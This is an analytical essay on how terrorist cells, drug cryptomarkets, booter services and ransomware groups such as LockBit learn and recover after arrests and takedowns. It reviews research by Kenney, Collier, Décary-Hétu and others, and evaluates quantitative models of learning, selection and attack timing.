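Kenney assessed what militants could learn online before 2010. Later technology narrowed the gap between reading and apprenticeship. By the mid-2010s, members of the Islamic State in Syria were coaching attackers in other countries through encrypted messages. Unlike a document, a coach can answer questions and correct a plan as it develops. But a remote coach still can't watch the attacker work or get to know the attacker's surroundings, so coaching by message probably improves planning more than practical work.

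A camp that has to stay hidden can offer little practice. By the early 2000s, many of the camps in Pakistan that trained European militants were a few tents in the mountains or a walled house in a town, with perhaps ten to twenty students. Mohammed Junaid Babar, a witness at the trial of men who had plotted to bomb targets in Britain, testified that students in one camp could fire only a couple of shots. They waited until the last day because the noise might attract the neighbours and the authorities. Two of the plotters reportedly received two days of bomb-making instruction.

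A former London police official told Kenney that militants in Pakistan, where much of the planning took place, were more likely than those in Britain to apply lessons from earlier attacks. An instructor in Pakistan could keep teaching new groups after his earlier students had died or gone to prison. But what those students had found out was more likely to be lost than his own knowledge, because he would know much less about what had happened to them in Britain. He could learn from the newspapers that a bomb had failed, but often not why.

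In a 2010 article for the institute's journal, Kenney describes a dilemma for militants under close surveillance. They need practice to gain mētis, but practice makes them easier to detect. If they avoid it, they make mistakes that alert officers can notice. Those mistakes help the police only if officers recognize them, and the officer who fined Ahmidan did not. The police can also slow a network's learning without catching anyone, as long as its members believe they are being watched.

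### What veterans and prisoners pass on

Veterans can demonstrate a task and tell stories about what went wrong, which gives a newcomer some of the experience without the risk. In Madrid, Amer Azizi, a veteran of Afghanistan and Bosnia, recruited several of the men who later took part in the bombings. Kenney describes the war stories Azizi told them and the admiration he inspired. There is less evidence that Azizi taught them how to plan an attack in a city, and his fighting experience might not have helped much with that.

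The Madrid bombers got some of their practical knowledge from ordinary crime. Ahmidan was an experienced drug dealer, and another dealer introduced him to the man who supplied the explosives in exchange for hashish. These men already knew how to make illegal deals in Spain. A militant group that has lost its veterans can therefore recruit people with useful experience from outside, and the police cannot cut off that supply by arresting the group's members. But such recruits may be unreliable. Two of the criminals in the plot were also police informants, although they misled their handlers.

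Prison removes veterans from operations but may give them new people to teach. Lamari served time in several Spanish prisons, where he recruited less experienced inmates. According to a police inspector, Lamari and other Algerian veterans taught recruits how to rob banks to raise money for attacks. Mohammed Achraf, another veteran, allegedly recruited inmates in three Spanish prisons for a plot to blow up the national court. An official of a prison officers' union told Kenney that Islamists and Basque separatists had met in prison and allegedly exchanged general information, such as where to obtain explosives.

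This evidence is stronger for recruitment than for the teaching of skills. Achraf's plot never got beyond planning, and nobody showed that Lamari taught the other Madrid bombers to build their devices. Kenney is also cautious about how often prisons produce terrorists. He cites the criminologist Mark Hamm, who interviewed chaplains and prisoners in California and Florida and found that extremist groups very rarely recruited there. Kenney also doubts the common claim that Ahmidan became a militant in prison, because Ahmidan's widow said his views hardened after he returned to Spain. Prisons can preserve a network's contacts and commitment, but prisoners have few chances to practise their skills and soon fall behind changes in police methods.

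### Al-Qaeda without its Afghan base

When al-Qaeda lost Afghanistan, it lost its camps and central planning staff at the same time. In *Al-Qaeda's Innovative Improvisers* (2006), Calvert Jones asked how this would change what the organization could learn. The article is more favourable to networks than the 2008 article Jones wrote with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in which they doubted the advantages of networks.

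Jones uses James March's 1991 distinction between exploration and exploitation. An organization explores when it searches for new ideas, takes risks and experiments, and it exploits what it knows when it refines a method and carries it out more professionally. An organization that only explores has many half-finished ideas, and one that only exploits stagnates. Jones expected a dispersed al-Qaeda to become better at exploration and worse at exploitation, and described its militants as "innovative improvisers".

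Scattered members were supposed to explore more because they would work with other groups and learn from them, meet people outside their usual circles, and be able to try their own ideas without asking a council in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda had rejected Zuhayr Hilal al-Thubayti for foreign missions because of his poor training results. After the camps closed, he was free to plan an operation against American naval ships in the Strait of Gibraltar, but the Moroccan authorities arrested him. Jones presents this as an example of greater freedom to experiment, though it is at least as good an example of what the organization lost, since his results in the camps had correctly shown that he was unsuitable.

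Casual contacts may bring in new ideas, but Jones acknowledges that they can also reduce security. Ramzi Yousef, a terrorist with loose links to al-Qaeda, recruited a South African student whose passport and appearance were unlikely to arouse suspicion. The student carried suitcases of explosives for him but later betrayed him, and a betrayed organizer cannot build on the ideas such contacts bring.

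Much of the argument for better exploration comes from studies of biotechnology firms and Silicon Valley, where employees who leave do not usually give their employer's secrets to the police. Jones offers hypotheses and does not measure whether al-Qaeda's methods became more varied after 2001. By 2008 Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones were arguing that decentralization would cut members off from outside information, which is hard to reconcile with more exploration. The prediction that attacks would become less professional has held up better, at least in the West. New ideas are of limited use if the people who try them are killed or caught before they can improve them.

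### A model of what a group retains

A simple model shows how learning and losses combine. Let *K* be the amount a group knows, in arbitrary units. Each year it gains *g* units of new knowledge and forgets a share *d* of what it has. Arrests and deaths remove a share *a* of its members, who take their knowledge with them, except for the share *c* that the group has stored outside people's heads. If recruits replace the lost members but arrive knowing nothing, then

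change in *K* per year = *g* − (*d* + *a*(1 − *c*))*K*.

The group loses more each year as it comes to know more, until losses equal gains. Setting the change to zero gives the level at which *K* settles:

*K*\* = *g* / (*d* + *a*(1 − *c*)).

Suppose that *g* = 10, *d* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.4. These numbers are invented, as are all the others used with the model. If the group stores nothing, *K* settles at 10/0.5 = 20. If it stores 80 percent of its knowledge, *K* settles at 10/0.18, or about 56. The group ends up knowing almost three times as much in the second case, even though it learns no faster.

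A group that starts with no knowledge approaches these levels gradually. After *t* years its knowledge is *K*\*(1 − e^(−*λt*)), where *λ* = *d* + *a*(1 − *c*). The table adds a third group that learns twice as fast but stores nothing.

| Group | After 1 year | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns 10 a year, stores nothing | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| Learns 10 a year, stores 80% | 9 | 33 | 56 |
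| Learns 20 a year, stores nothing | 16 | 37 | 40 |

In the model, the fast learner is ahead for the first six and a half years, and then the group with better storage overtakes it. Storage therefore matters a great deal to an organization that lasts but little to a cell that attacks once and disappears. This fits the contrast between PIRA and the European cells, although that contrast is visible without the model, and the model does not prove what caused it.

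The same equation can describe an enforcement agency. If an agency also learns 10 units a year and forgets a tenth of what it knows, but loses only 5 percent of its staff, *K* settles at about 67 even if nobody writes anything down. Because its people stay, an agency can learn more slowly than its opponents and still know as much. But the model counts knowledge of last year's smuggling route the same as knowledge of this year's, so the agency may still know less that is useful.

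Several of the model's assumptions are clearly wrong, including that everyone knows the same amount. If the people police remove know twice as much as the average member, the group with no storage settles at 11 instead of 20. If they know only a quarter as much, it settles at 50. An agency can't distinguish these cases by counting arrests.

The model also assumes that a group can store every kind of knowledge equally well. Suppose instead that half of the 10 units learned each year are techne (technical knowledge), of which the group can store 80 percent in manuals, and half are mētis (practical skill), of which it can store none. Techne then settles at about 28 units, compared with 10 without manuals, while mētis still settles at 10. If an attack requires both, the group may be hardly more capable than it would be without manuals, which is close to what Kenney found.

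New learning is unlikely to stay constant either. Arrests can teach survivors what to avoid, but fear of arrest also makes them practise less. If police pressure halves *g*, the group that stores 80 percent of its knowledge settles at 28 instead of 56. The changes that Jones expected in al-Qaeda can also work against each other. If dispersal raised *g* from 10 to 15 but reduced *c* from 0.8 to 0.2, *K* would fall from 56 to about 36.

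Gradual loss is the assumption that fits small cells worst. A group of a thousand may lose about 400 people in a typical year, but a cell of ten may lose nobody for two years and then everyone in one night, so an average loss rate describes neither outcome. Once all the members are lost, their stored knowledge is useful only if someone outside the cell is able to find and understand it and willing to use it.

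## When the knowledge is stored in software

A computer program is easier to take over from someone else than a manual, because people can run it without knowing how it works. In September 2016 the author of Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected devices and used them to knock websites offline, posted its source code on HackForums, a large discussion site for hackers. He apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy, according to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). Three weeks later, devices running Mirai attacked an internet infrastructure company, and Twitter, PayPal and Netflix had outages. American courts sentenced three men in 2018 for writing and using the program, but people who had downloaded the code could still use it.

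The Provisional IRA lost its early missile research because of an arrest, whereas Mirai's author, fearing arrest, released the source code and so spread the method to strangers. In the earlier stock model, a group that relies on such software stores nearly all of this knowledge outside its members' heads. But a program holds mostly techne. The people running a criminal business still need mētis to deal with customers and judge whom to trust, although AI agents that share records of their work might pass on some of that.

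### What a takedown leaves behind

Much online crime is a service business built on such programs. Customers of a "booter" pay $10 to $20 a month to order attacks that flood someone's internet connection with traffic. Drug dealers sell through cryptomarkets, websites that look like eBay but conceal their users' identities. Ransomware groups supply software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and partners called affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the money.

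When the police seize one of these services, other people often still have copies of the software. Collier and colleagues note that the source code of many booters has leaked. The customers also still want what they were buying.

Anyone can also learn what went wrong by reading a police press release or an online discussion of a seizure, whereas the Cali traffickers had to pay lawyers to study court cases. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) summarizes earlier research which found that after the police shut down drug markets in 2013 and 2014, participants adopted more secure ways of communicating and the markets tightened their login checks. A dealer who had never used the seized markets could learn from their failure, while a dealer in a compartmented network might not have heard about a failure elsewhere in it.

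Other losses are harder to replace. New servers cost money, and someone has to maintain them. In slides for their study, Collier and colleagues suggest that the police target the people who manage the servers, because the work takes some technical skill but is tedious and brings little status. Software also can't restore a person's anonymity once the police have identified them.

A reputation is even harder to replace, because software works equally well for whoever has it, while trust depends on who is using the name. If a stranger copies a dealer's page to a new site, including years of praise from customers, buyers can't tell from that praise whether the stranger will deliver.

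### How quickly trade came back

In November 2014, police from 16 European countries and the United States arrested 17 people and closed several drug markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed five of the largest markets from January 2014 to March 2015. The police seized three of them and left the other two alone. The data covered 7,280 dealers and came from an independent researcher who had regularly copied the sites' pages. The number of comments served as a measure of sales because buyers usually leave feedback.

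Sales fell for about nine weeks, then grew quickly. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni put them at about twice their earlier level two months after the operation. The rate at which new dealers joined also took about two months to recover. How long the number of active dealers took to recover is less clear. The article's discussion gives about a month, but in its description of the weekly figures, the number falls until December and nears its October peak only at the end of the study. Prices did not rise, although a standard theory of drug enforcement predicts that dealers will charge more when their risks increase.

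The copied pages were incomplete, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni did not test whether the changes were statistically significant. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tested this with data from 39 markets and found a significant drop of 627 sellers' names after Onymous. The drop was larger, at 910, when Evolution, then the largest market, closed in 2015 after its administrators disappeared with their customers' money. The theft may have driven away more sellers than the police had, although Evolution's size could also explain the difference.

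Collier and colleagues had a longer and more regular series of data for booters. They counted attacks that reached a set of decoy computers, and for June 2016 to April 2019 they estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the season and the underlying growth. Attacks fell significantly below that level five times, and each fall came at about the time of a known event:

| Event | Average drop in attacks | Duration |
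|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Mirai sentencing and other police actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

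The researchers found the drops first and then looked for explanations, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make a coincidence less likely for Webstresser. After its seizure, attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled. Collier and colleagues think this was revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

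HackForums closed its booter section after an FBI agent telephoned the site's owner, and customers lost the place where they had found and compared booters. This closure had the longest effect of any case, though the police seized nothing. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018. That December, the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, which also had a lasting effect on the market's structure. The third ended up with about 60 percent of the market, and one of the two that had closed returned in March under a similar name.

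Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, timed how long individual booters took to return after two later waves of seizures:

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new address to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |
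| Fall in attacks worldwide | 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

These are among the few direct measurements of recovery time for any illicit business. Once operators had a new address, they got their sites working faster in the second wave than in the first, and Vu and colleagues suggest that they were better prepared. But nine of the eleven booters in the second wave had already come back from the first, in which 23 others had disappeared. The faster times could therefore reflect selection, if slower or discouraged operators had already left. The full time from seizure to return was longer in the second wave, and there were too few booters to test either difference reliably.

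The returning sites also do not explain why attacks recovered. After the first wave, their new addresses received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones had, but the number of attacks returned to normal in about six weeks. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both waves, and small new booters were opening. The police may not have caused all of the six-week fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

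### What did not come back

Few of the dealers whose markets closed in Operation Onymous reappeared under recognizable names. Of those who had sold only on the seized markets, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found 6 percent on the two surviving markets after four weeks and 8 percent after twelve. Of the dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets, 81 percent were still selling there after twelve weeks. The figure was 89 percent for dealers who had sold on both kinds of market and so, in effect, had kept a second reputation on a market the police had not seized.

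The researchers matched dealers by similar names, so a dealer who returned under a completely different name would appear to have quit. Either way, the dealer's old reputation was lost. Buyers concentrated their purchases on fewer dealers, presumably those they trusted most. The market recovered without most of the known sellers from the seized markets, which suggests that much of the recovery came from other dealers replacing them rather than from individual dealers learning to evade the police.

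In July 2017 the FBI and the Dutch police attacked trust more directly, in a joint effort called Operation Bayonet. The FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest drug market, and said nothing. Many of its users moved to another market, Hansa, which the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The Dutch police ran Hansa for 27 days and disabled the encryption of private messages, which let them read customers' street addresses. They then closed the market and announced what they had done.

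To find out how sellers responded, *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) traced the histories of all 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the next market leader, in July and August. About half had sold on AlphaBay alone, 2 percent on Hansa alone, and 8 percent on both. The other 40 percent had no traceable history. Of the 131 with a known past, a third had changed their username, the encryption key buyers could recognize them by, or both. After the police revealed what they had done at Hansa, sellers stopped arriving from there, while the number with no traceable history kept growing.

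Van Wegberg and Verburgh found signs that some sellers gave up months or years of reputation because the police might know their old names. Buyers and sellers as a group found a substitute within weeks. Dream Market had been gaining about 20 users a day, and from July it gained more than 60 a day. The study did not measure total sales, so it cannot show how long the trade took to recover, and it followed sellers for only about six weeks after Hansa closed.

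The small number of sellers from Hansa is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hansa was a much smaller market than AlphaBay and would have supplied few migrants anyway. Some sellers without a history may also have been real beginners. Chua (2021) provides more direct support, having measured trust around the same operation. Trust declined after the police impersonated Hansa's administrators, but not after the ordinary closure of AlphaBay.

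Sellers have since found a way to carry a reputation with them. In June 2025 a police operation led by Germany closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than half a million active users and 17,000 listings. Sellers reappeared on other sites within hours and used digital signatures to identify themselves, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. A signature shows only that someone holds the seller's old key, and that person could be a police officer who has seized the seller's computer. Sellers can therefore move their reputations quickly as long as buyers believe that the police don't have the keys, which Hansa gave buyers a reason to doubt. Nobody appears to have published sales figures from before and after Archetyp's closure, so the sellers' quick return doesn't show how soon the trade recovered.

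### LockBit's quick return and slow recovery

LockBit, a ransomware group that emerged at the end of 2019, depended on the trust of its affiliates and its victims. Affiliates had to believe that it would pay them and protect their identities. Victims had to believe that if they paid, they would get their files back and LockBit would delete the copies it had stolen. It may have had as many as 7,000 victims, according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*.

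On 20 February 2024, after a mock countdown on social media, the UK's National Crime Agency announced that it controlled LockBit's systems. The agency and its foreign partners had taken down 34 servers, closed 14,000 accounts and frozen more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. *LockBit Ransomware Disrupted* (Riehle, 2024) reports two arrests, while Global Initiative's *The LockBit takedown* reports three. The police also disclosed that LockBit had kept stolen data that victims had paid it to delete. This gave later victims a reason not to pay, even if LockBit set up new servers.

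LockBit opened a new website within a week. Its leader posted a long account of the seizure, in which he blamed himself for not updating his server software. He had settled on a cause and told his affiliates in a few days, much faster than the Pentagon usually bought equipment. The group's programmers had also been working on new software. During the operation, investigators obtained an unfinished version with a completely new code base, which the security company Trend Micro describes in *Pushing the Outer Limits* (2024).

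The business recovered much more slowly than the website. In May 2024 the authorities named LockBit's alleged leader and imposed sanctions on him, which made it legally risky for many victims to pay him. American prosecutors also charged him on 26 counts. The National Crime Agency said then that LockBit had 69 active affiliates, down from 194 before the seizure, and that its monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent. It also accused the group of filling its new site with old victims to look busier. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79 percent in the second half of 2024.

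Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut* reports that the police announced four more arrests and further sanctions later in 2024. In May 2025 an unknown hacker published data from LockBit's system for affiliates, including its negotiations with victims, further undermining its claim that it could keep secrets. But the group survived, announcing a fifth version of its software in September 2025 and claiming new victims again by the end of the year. It had restored its website in less than a week but was still rebuilding its business more than 18 months later.

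Some of these figures deserve caution because the National Crime Agency was judging its own operation, and ransomware groups decide which victims to list. LockBit's business could also decline without ransomware declining, since its affiliates could switch to other groups. When the police closed an earlier group, Hive, its affiliates switched to LockBit and another group, BlackCat. Reported attacks dipped for a month and soon picked up, according to a researcher quoted in Duo's *Challenges remain in evaluating ransomware crackdowns*.

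Chainalysis estimated that total ransomware payments fell by about a third in 2024, so rivals do not seem to have replaced all of the lost income that year. But BlackCat had also collapsed and more victims were refusing to pay, so the seizure of LockBit accounts for an unknown part of the fall. Groups that the police target often recover partially, as LockBit did. Tom Meurs found in his doctoral research that Dutch police disrupted about half of the ransomware groups they acted against, and that the survivors usually attacked fewer and less prominent victims, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*.

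### How the police changed their approach

In 2013 American police closed Silk Road, the first large cryptomarket, and its dealers moved to other markets. The next year, police closed several markets at once in Operation Onymous, and trade recovered in about two months. By 2017 the police were using this migration, which they had treated as an unavoidable side effect, to draw people to a market they controlled. Their aim was now to make people afraid to use the next website as well as to remove the current one. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) documents a similar turn towards influencing users in operations against booters.

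Research helped the police learn. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones kept rising. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the advertisements ended. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and the agency and the Dutch police used advertisements again in later operations. Before the seizures of December 2022, researchers also tested and ranked booters every week so that the police could choose the largest.

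The National Crime Agency prepared for that operation by setting up fake booters, which warned people who tried to register that they were breaking the law. Vu and colleagues counted about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded after about a week. The change in attitudes seems to have lasted longer. Five years earlier, HackForums users had mostly dismissed the British police as unskilled. The few posts about the agency were now more often about fear of arrest.

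The police also became quicker. Four years passed between the FBI's seizures in 2018 and the larger operation of 2022, but the next wave followed in less than five months. But attacks stayed down for only about six weeks after the 2022 seizures, compared with at least ten in 2018, and the third operation had no clear effect. Closing individual websites faster was of limited use when their customers could find others.

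Unlike most police methods, deception can keep working after the police reveal it. A new scanner loses much of its value once smugglers know about it, but exposing a fake market makes users wonder about every other market. This suspicion spreads through the same online discussions as technical lessons. One HackForums user warned others to avoid booter sites completely because some were police traps, which is what the police wanted people to think. A drawback of deception is that it can involve letting crime continue, as when drug dealers kept trading on Hansa while the Dutch police ran it. Vu and colleagues also point out that such operations raise questions about entrapment and unintended harm.

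It is also unclear whether the police should attack a seller's reputation or the service itself. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) compares the two in an online experiment by interfering with sellers' ratings or with deliveries. Its main finding is that disrupting only some deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. This may be because buyers cannot easily tell whether the goods went missing or the seller cheated them, so a failed delivery can damage trust even when nobody tampers with the ratings. The effect may be smaller in real markets, because participants in an experiment cannot move to another market and start again under a new name, as the sellers on Dream Market could.

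## How learning speed is measured, and when speed pays

The booters that police seized in May 2023 had shorter set-up times, perhaps because their operators had learned to work faster or because slower operators had quit. Most claims about how fast illicit networks adapt leave the same two explanations open, because outsiders can usually see which methods a trade as a whole uses but can't follow each group from year to year.

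### Separating learning from selection

Suppose ten groups smuggle cocaine and four of them use a new method. The police break up four of the six groups that use the old one. Four of the six remaining groups now use the new method, so its share has risen from 40 to 67 percent, although no group has changed what it does. If one of the two remaining users of the old method then switches, the share reaches 83 percent, even though only that group has learned anything.

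Biologists separate the two effects with an equation that George Price published in 1970. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives its standard form as

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

For the smugglers, *z* is 1 if a group uses the new method and 0 if it doesn't, while *w* is 1 if the group survives and 0 if the police break it up. A bar means an average, so *z̄* is the share of groups using the new method and *w̄* is the share that survive. Δ means a change. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection and is positive if groups using the new method survive more often than the others. The last term averages the changes that surviving groups make.

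In the example, *w̄* is 0.6. The covariance is the average of *wz* minus the product of the two averages, or 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16. One group in ten survived and switched, so the last term is 0.1. Dividing both terms by 0.6 shows that selection raised the new method's share by 26.7 percentage points and switching raised it by 16.7.

The equation only divides up a change that has already happened. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that it is a mathematical identity, and so always true, and that the averages alone cannot predict later changes. The last term also counts every change of method, including one a new leader made on a whim, so it sets an upper limit on learning in this example.

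Even the division between switching and selection is partly a matter of choice. The biologist Steven Frank derived another version of the equation, in which the last term averages the changes made by all ten groups, whether or not they survive. If the four lost groups never switched, switching accounts for 10 points in this version and selection for 33. Anyone who claims that learning explains a certain share of a change therefore has to specify which version they used.

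Both versions need the same data, which *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists as an earlier population, a later one, the trait of every member, and a link from each later member to an earlier one. These links are hard to establish for traffickers. After the Medellín and Cali groups fell, hundreds of smaller enterprises took over the Colombian trade, and nobody could say exactly which descended from which. A newcomer with no predecessor doesn't fit either term. If two new groups join the six survivors and use the new method, its share rises to 88 percent without any further learning or selection among the original ten.

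### Which groups survive

Selection can also make traffickers more capable on average over time, even if no individual trafficker improves. Felbab-Brown, in *Drugs and drones*, writes that enforcement has tended to "weed out the least competent traffickers" and leave the toughest and most adaptable.

The commentary gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how strong the effect of selection could be. Suppose there are 100 crews, half of them careful, and each year the police catch 20 percent of the careful crews and 50 percent of the careless ones. After five years, 91 percent of the survivors are careful, but only 18 crews are left. If newcomers replace every lost crew and half of the newcomers are careless, the careful share levels off at about 71 percent. Selection alone can therefore produce a small, skilled population, but the trade needs newcomers to stay large, and they keep it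 mixed.

The effect reverses if the police mainly catch the ablest people. Felbab-Brown criticizes pursuing leaders for a different reason: in Mexico it broke up criminal groups without making them less violent. The same commentary gives two cases in which a defence worked against nearly everyone. Anti-theft devices sharply reduced car theft, and safe rooms on ships, together with naval patrols, sharply reduced piracy off Somalia. Presumably, the few thieves and pirates who could defeat these measures were not enough to rebuild the business.

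In *Darwinian Selection in Asymmetric Warfare* (2009), Dominic Johnson argues that the weaker side adapts faster because its fighters are more varied, because the stronger side kills more of them, and because they stay in the war for years while foreign soldiers go home after short tours. His evidence includes the number of enemy soldiers killed for each American killed in Vietnam, which showed no clear trend between 1966 and 1968. A similar ratio for Iraq showed no American improvement from 2003 to 2006.

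Johnson calls this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. But the ratio would also stay level if neither side adapted. The third part of the argument is more about learning than selection, because fighters who stay for years gain experience.

A military briefing quoted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) concludes that counterinsurgents "appear mainly to adapt, insurgents to evolve", although more tightly organized insurgent groups may adapt more deliberately. The briefing appears to come from a 2008 talk by the counterinsurgency adviser David Kilcullen, which Fabius Maximus (2011) lists. If the briefing is right, an army could learn faster than every insurgent group it fights and still face opponents whose methods keep changing.

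### Timing fatal attacks

Another approach is to measure whether attacks come closer together in time. The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues did this for Afghanistan and Iraq in a July 2011 article in *Science*. The preprint, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011), gives the details. JIEDDO, the Pentagon's organization for countering homemade bombs, helped pay for the work.

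The researchers took the dates of coalition deaths from iCasualties, a public website. They covered Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003, both until the summer of 2010. For each province, they counted the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier and fitted the intervals between these fatal days to

*τ*ₙ = *τ*₁*n*⁻ᵇ.

Here *τ*₁ is the interval between the first two fatal days, *τ*ₙ is the *n*th interval, and *b* measures how quickly the intervals shrink. The intervals stay the same if *b* is 0 and halve each time *n* quadruples if *b* is 0.5. The formula has the same form as the one for the labour cost of aircraft, with time in place of cost.

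The values of *b* were spread around 0.5. In Afghanistan they closely followed the line *b* = 0.91 log₁₀*τ*₁ − 1.25, so intervals shrank faster in provinces where the first interval was long. If the first two fatal days are 100 days apart, the line gives a *b* of 0.57, and by the formula the tenth interval is about 27 days and the hundredth about seven. Johnson and colleagues estimated the line from other provinces and used it to predict fatal days in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah from the first interval alone. The predictions were fairly close, although later attacks tended to come more slowly than predicted. The other provinces' data came from the same years, so this was a test on past events and not a forecast.

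Together, the two equations imply that every province on the line reaches an interval of about 24 days at about its thirteenth fatal day, however long its first interval was. This pattern may be real, but chance could produce part of it. Each province's *b* and starting interval come from the same fitted line, so if its first few intervals happen to be long, that line starts higher and falls more steeply.

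Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern as a race in which the insurgents sometimes get ahead of a slower military. They model the insurgents' lead as a running total of coin tosses, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. After *n* tosses, the typical size of the lead is proportional to the square root of *n*. If attacks become more frequent as the lead grows, the intervals between them shrink with *b* = 0.5. The military is mostly ahead in about half of such races, which would explain why about half the provinces had too few fatal days to analyse.

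Any process that gave the insurgents a growing lead would fit the data equally well, even one that involved no learning. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* presented the result as evidence of growing skill, but the intervals between fatal days could also shrink because insurgents recruited more people, obtained more explosives or had more patrols to attack. The researchers reject troop numbers as the main cause, partly because fatal days became rarer in Iraq after the United States sent more troops in 2007. This shows that more troops don't always lead to more fatal days, but troop numbers could still have mattered in Afghanistan.

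*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, criticises the data used by Johnson and colleagues. Their study covered about 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, where military records showed at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or that troops found first. In Iraq, the figures were about 1,200 and 86,000. The study therefore used 2 percent of the known bombs in Afghanistan and 1.4 percent in Iraq, and it left out attacks on civilians and local forces. Johnson and colleagues had excluded non-fatal attacks because they happened almost daily, leaving no intervals to analyse. With only fatal attacks counted, better armour that lets soldiers survive a bomb would look the same in the data as less capable insurgents.

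*Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applies the formula to attacks by a state and treats *b* as a measure of relative advantage. But an increase like the one in Task Force 714's raids may come from extra people, aircraft and money as well as from learning.

### More attackers or better ones

Johnson and colleagues built on an early version of *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009). The final version, from 2012, used a database of attacks by 910 terrorist groups worldwide between 1968 and 2008. It found a similar pattern, which it attributed to the groups' growth. The median wait for the next attack fell from 124 days after a group's first attack to 35 days by the twelfth and 21 by the twenty-fifth.

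Clauset and Gleditsch suggest that a group starts as one small cell and gains recruits from the publicity after each attack. The recruits form new cells, which plan their own attacks in parallel with the first cell. If one cell needs 120 days to prepare an attack, four cells can together produce one every 30 days on average, even though no cell works faster. In a simulation of 10,000 groups, this process made the typical wait between attacks proportional to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of attacks so far.

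The real groups matched that prediction. When Clauset and Gleditsch fitted the waits to *k*⁻ᵝ, they estimated *β* at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1. They argue that learning played a smaller part than growth, because learning on top of growth would have pushed *β* above 1. Their argument depends on each attack adding about the same number of fighters. If older groups gained fewer fighters per attack, growth alone would produce a *β* below 1, and learning could raise it to 1.

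The evidence for growth is also indirect. Clauset and Gleditsch had experts' rough estimates of each group's maximum size, but no yearly membership figures. Among 80 groups with at least two deadly attacks, the larger ones had shorter waits between attacks. Their explanation predicts this, but a group that attacks often for some other reason may also attract more members. Al-Qaeda in Iraq supports their view more directly. It attacked frequently from the start of its record, and it had already existed under another name, so it was not starting with a single cell.

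Selection may also explain some of the acceleration, since only groups that reached a twenty-fifth attack contribute to the last median. Groups that were always slow may have disappeared before then. But Clauset and Gleditsch found no group that slowed steadily over its lifetime, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

They also found that the number of deaths in an attack did not depend on a group's size or experience. Larger groups killed more people because they attacked more often. If experience had made groups much better at planning, their later attacks would probably have been deadlier, unless they preferred smaller attacks or the police had improved as well. This finding is consistent with Kenney's low opinion of how well most militants learn.

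An agency that mistakes growth for learning may respond by changing its own methods more often, which won't stop an organization that keeps adding cells. Gutfraind (2008) models recruitment, training and losses in *Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model*. In that model, an organization collapses if its overall strength and its number of foot soldiers both fall, but it often survives a fall in both strength and leaders. Clauset and Gleditsch expected the need for labour to limit cyber attacks too, though perhaps much less than physical ones.

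### A simulation of routes and seizures

Simulations let researchers specify exactly how each side learns, something observers can rarely determine in a real conflict. In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) simulated the cocaine trade through Central America with a model called NarcoLogic. The United States spent $4.7 billion on intercepting drugs in fiscal year 2016. The area it had to watch grew from two million square miles in 1996 to seven million by 2017.

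The simulation runs in monthly steps from the early 2000s to 2014. Local traffickers operate from fixed points on a map and decide where to send each shipment. Prices are higher further north, but longer journeys carry a greater risk of seizure. Two large trafficking organizations decide which local groups to use. If an organization loses more in a month than it will tolerate, it brings in new locations. Otherwise, it drops the riskiest ones to save money.

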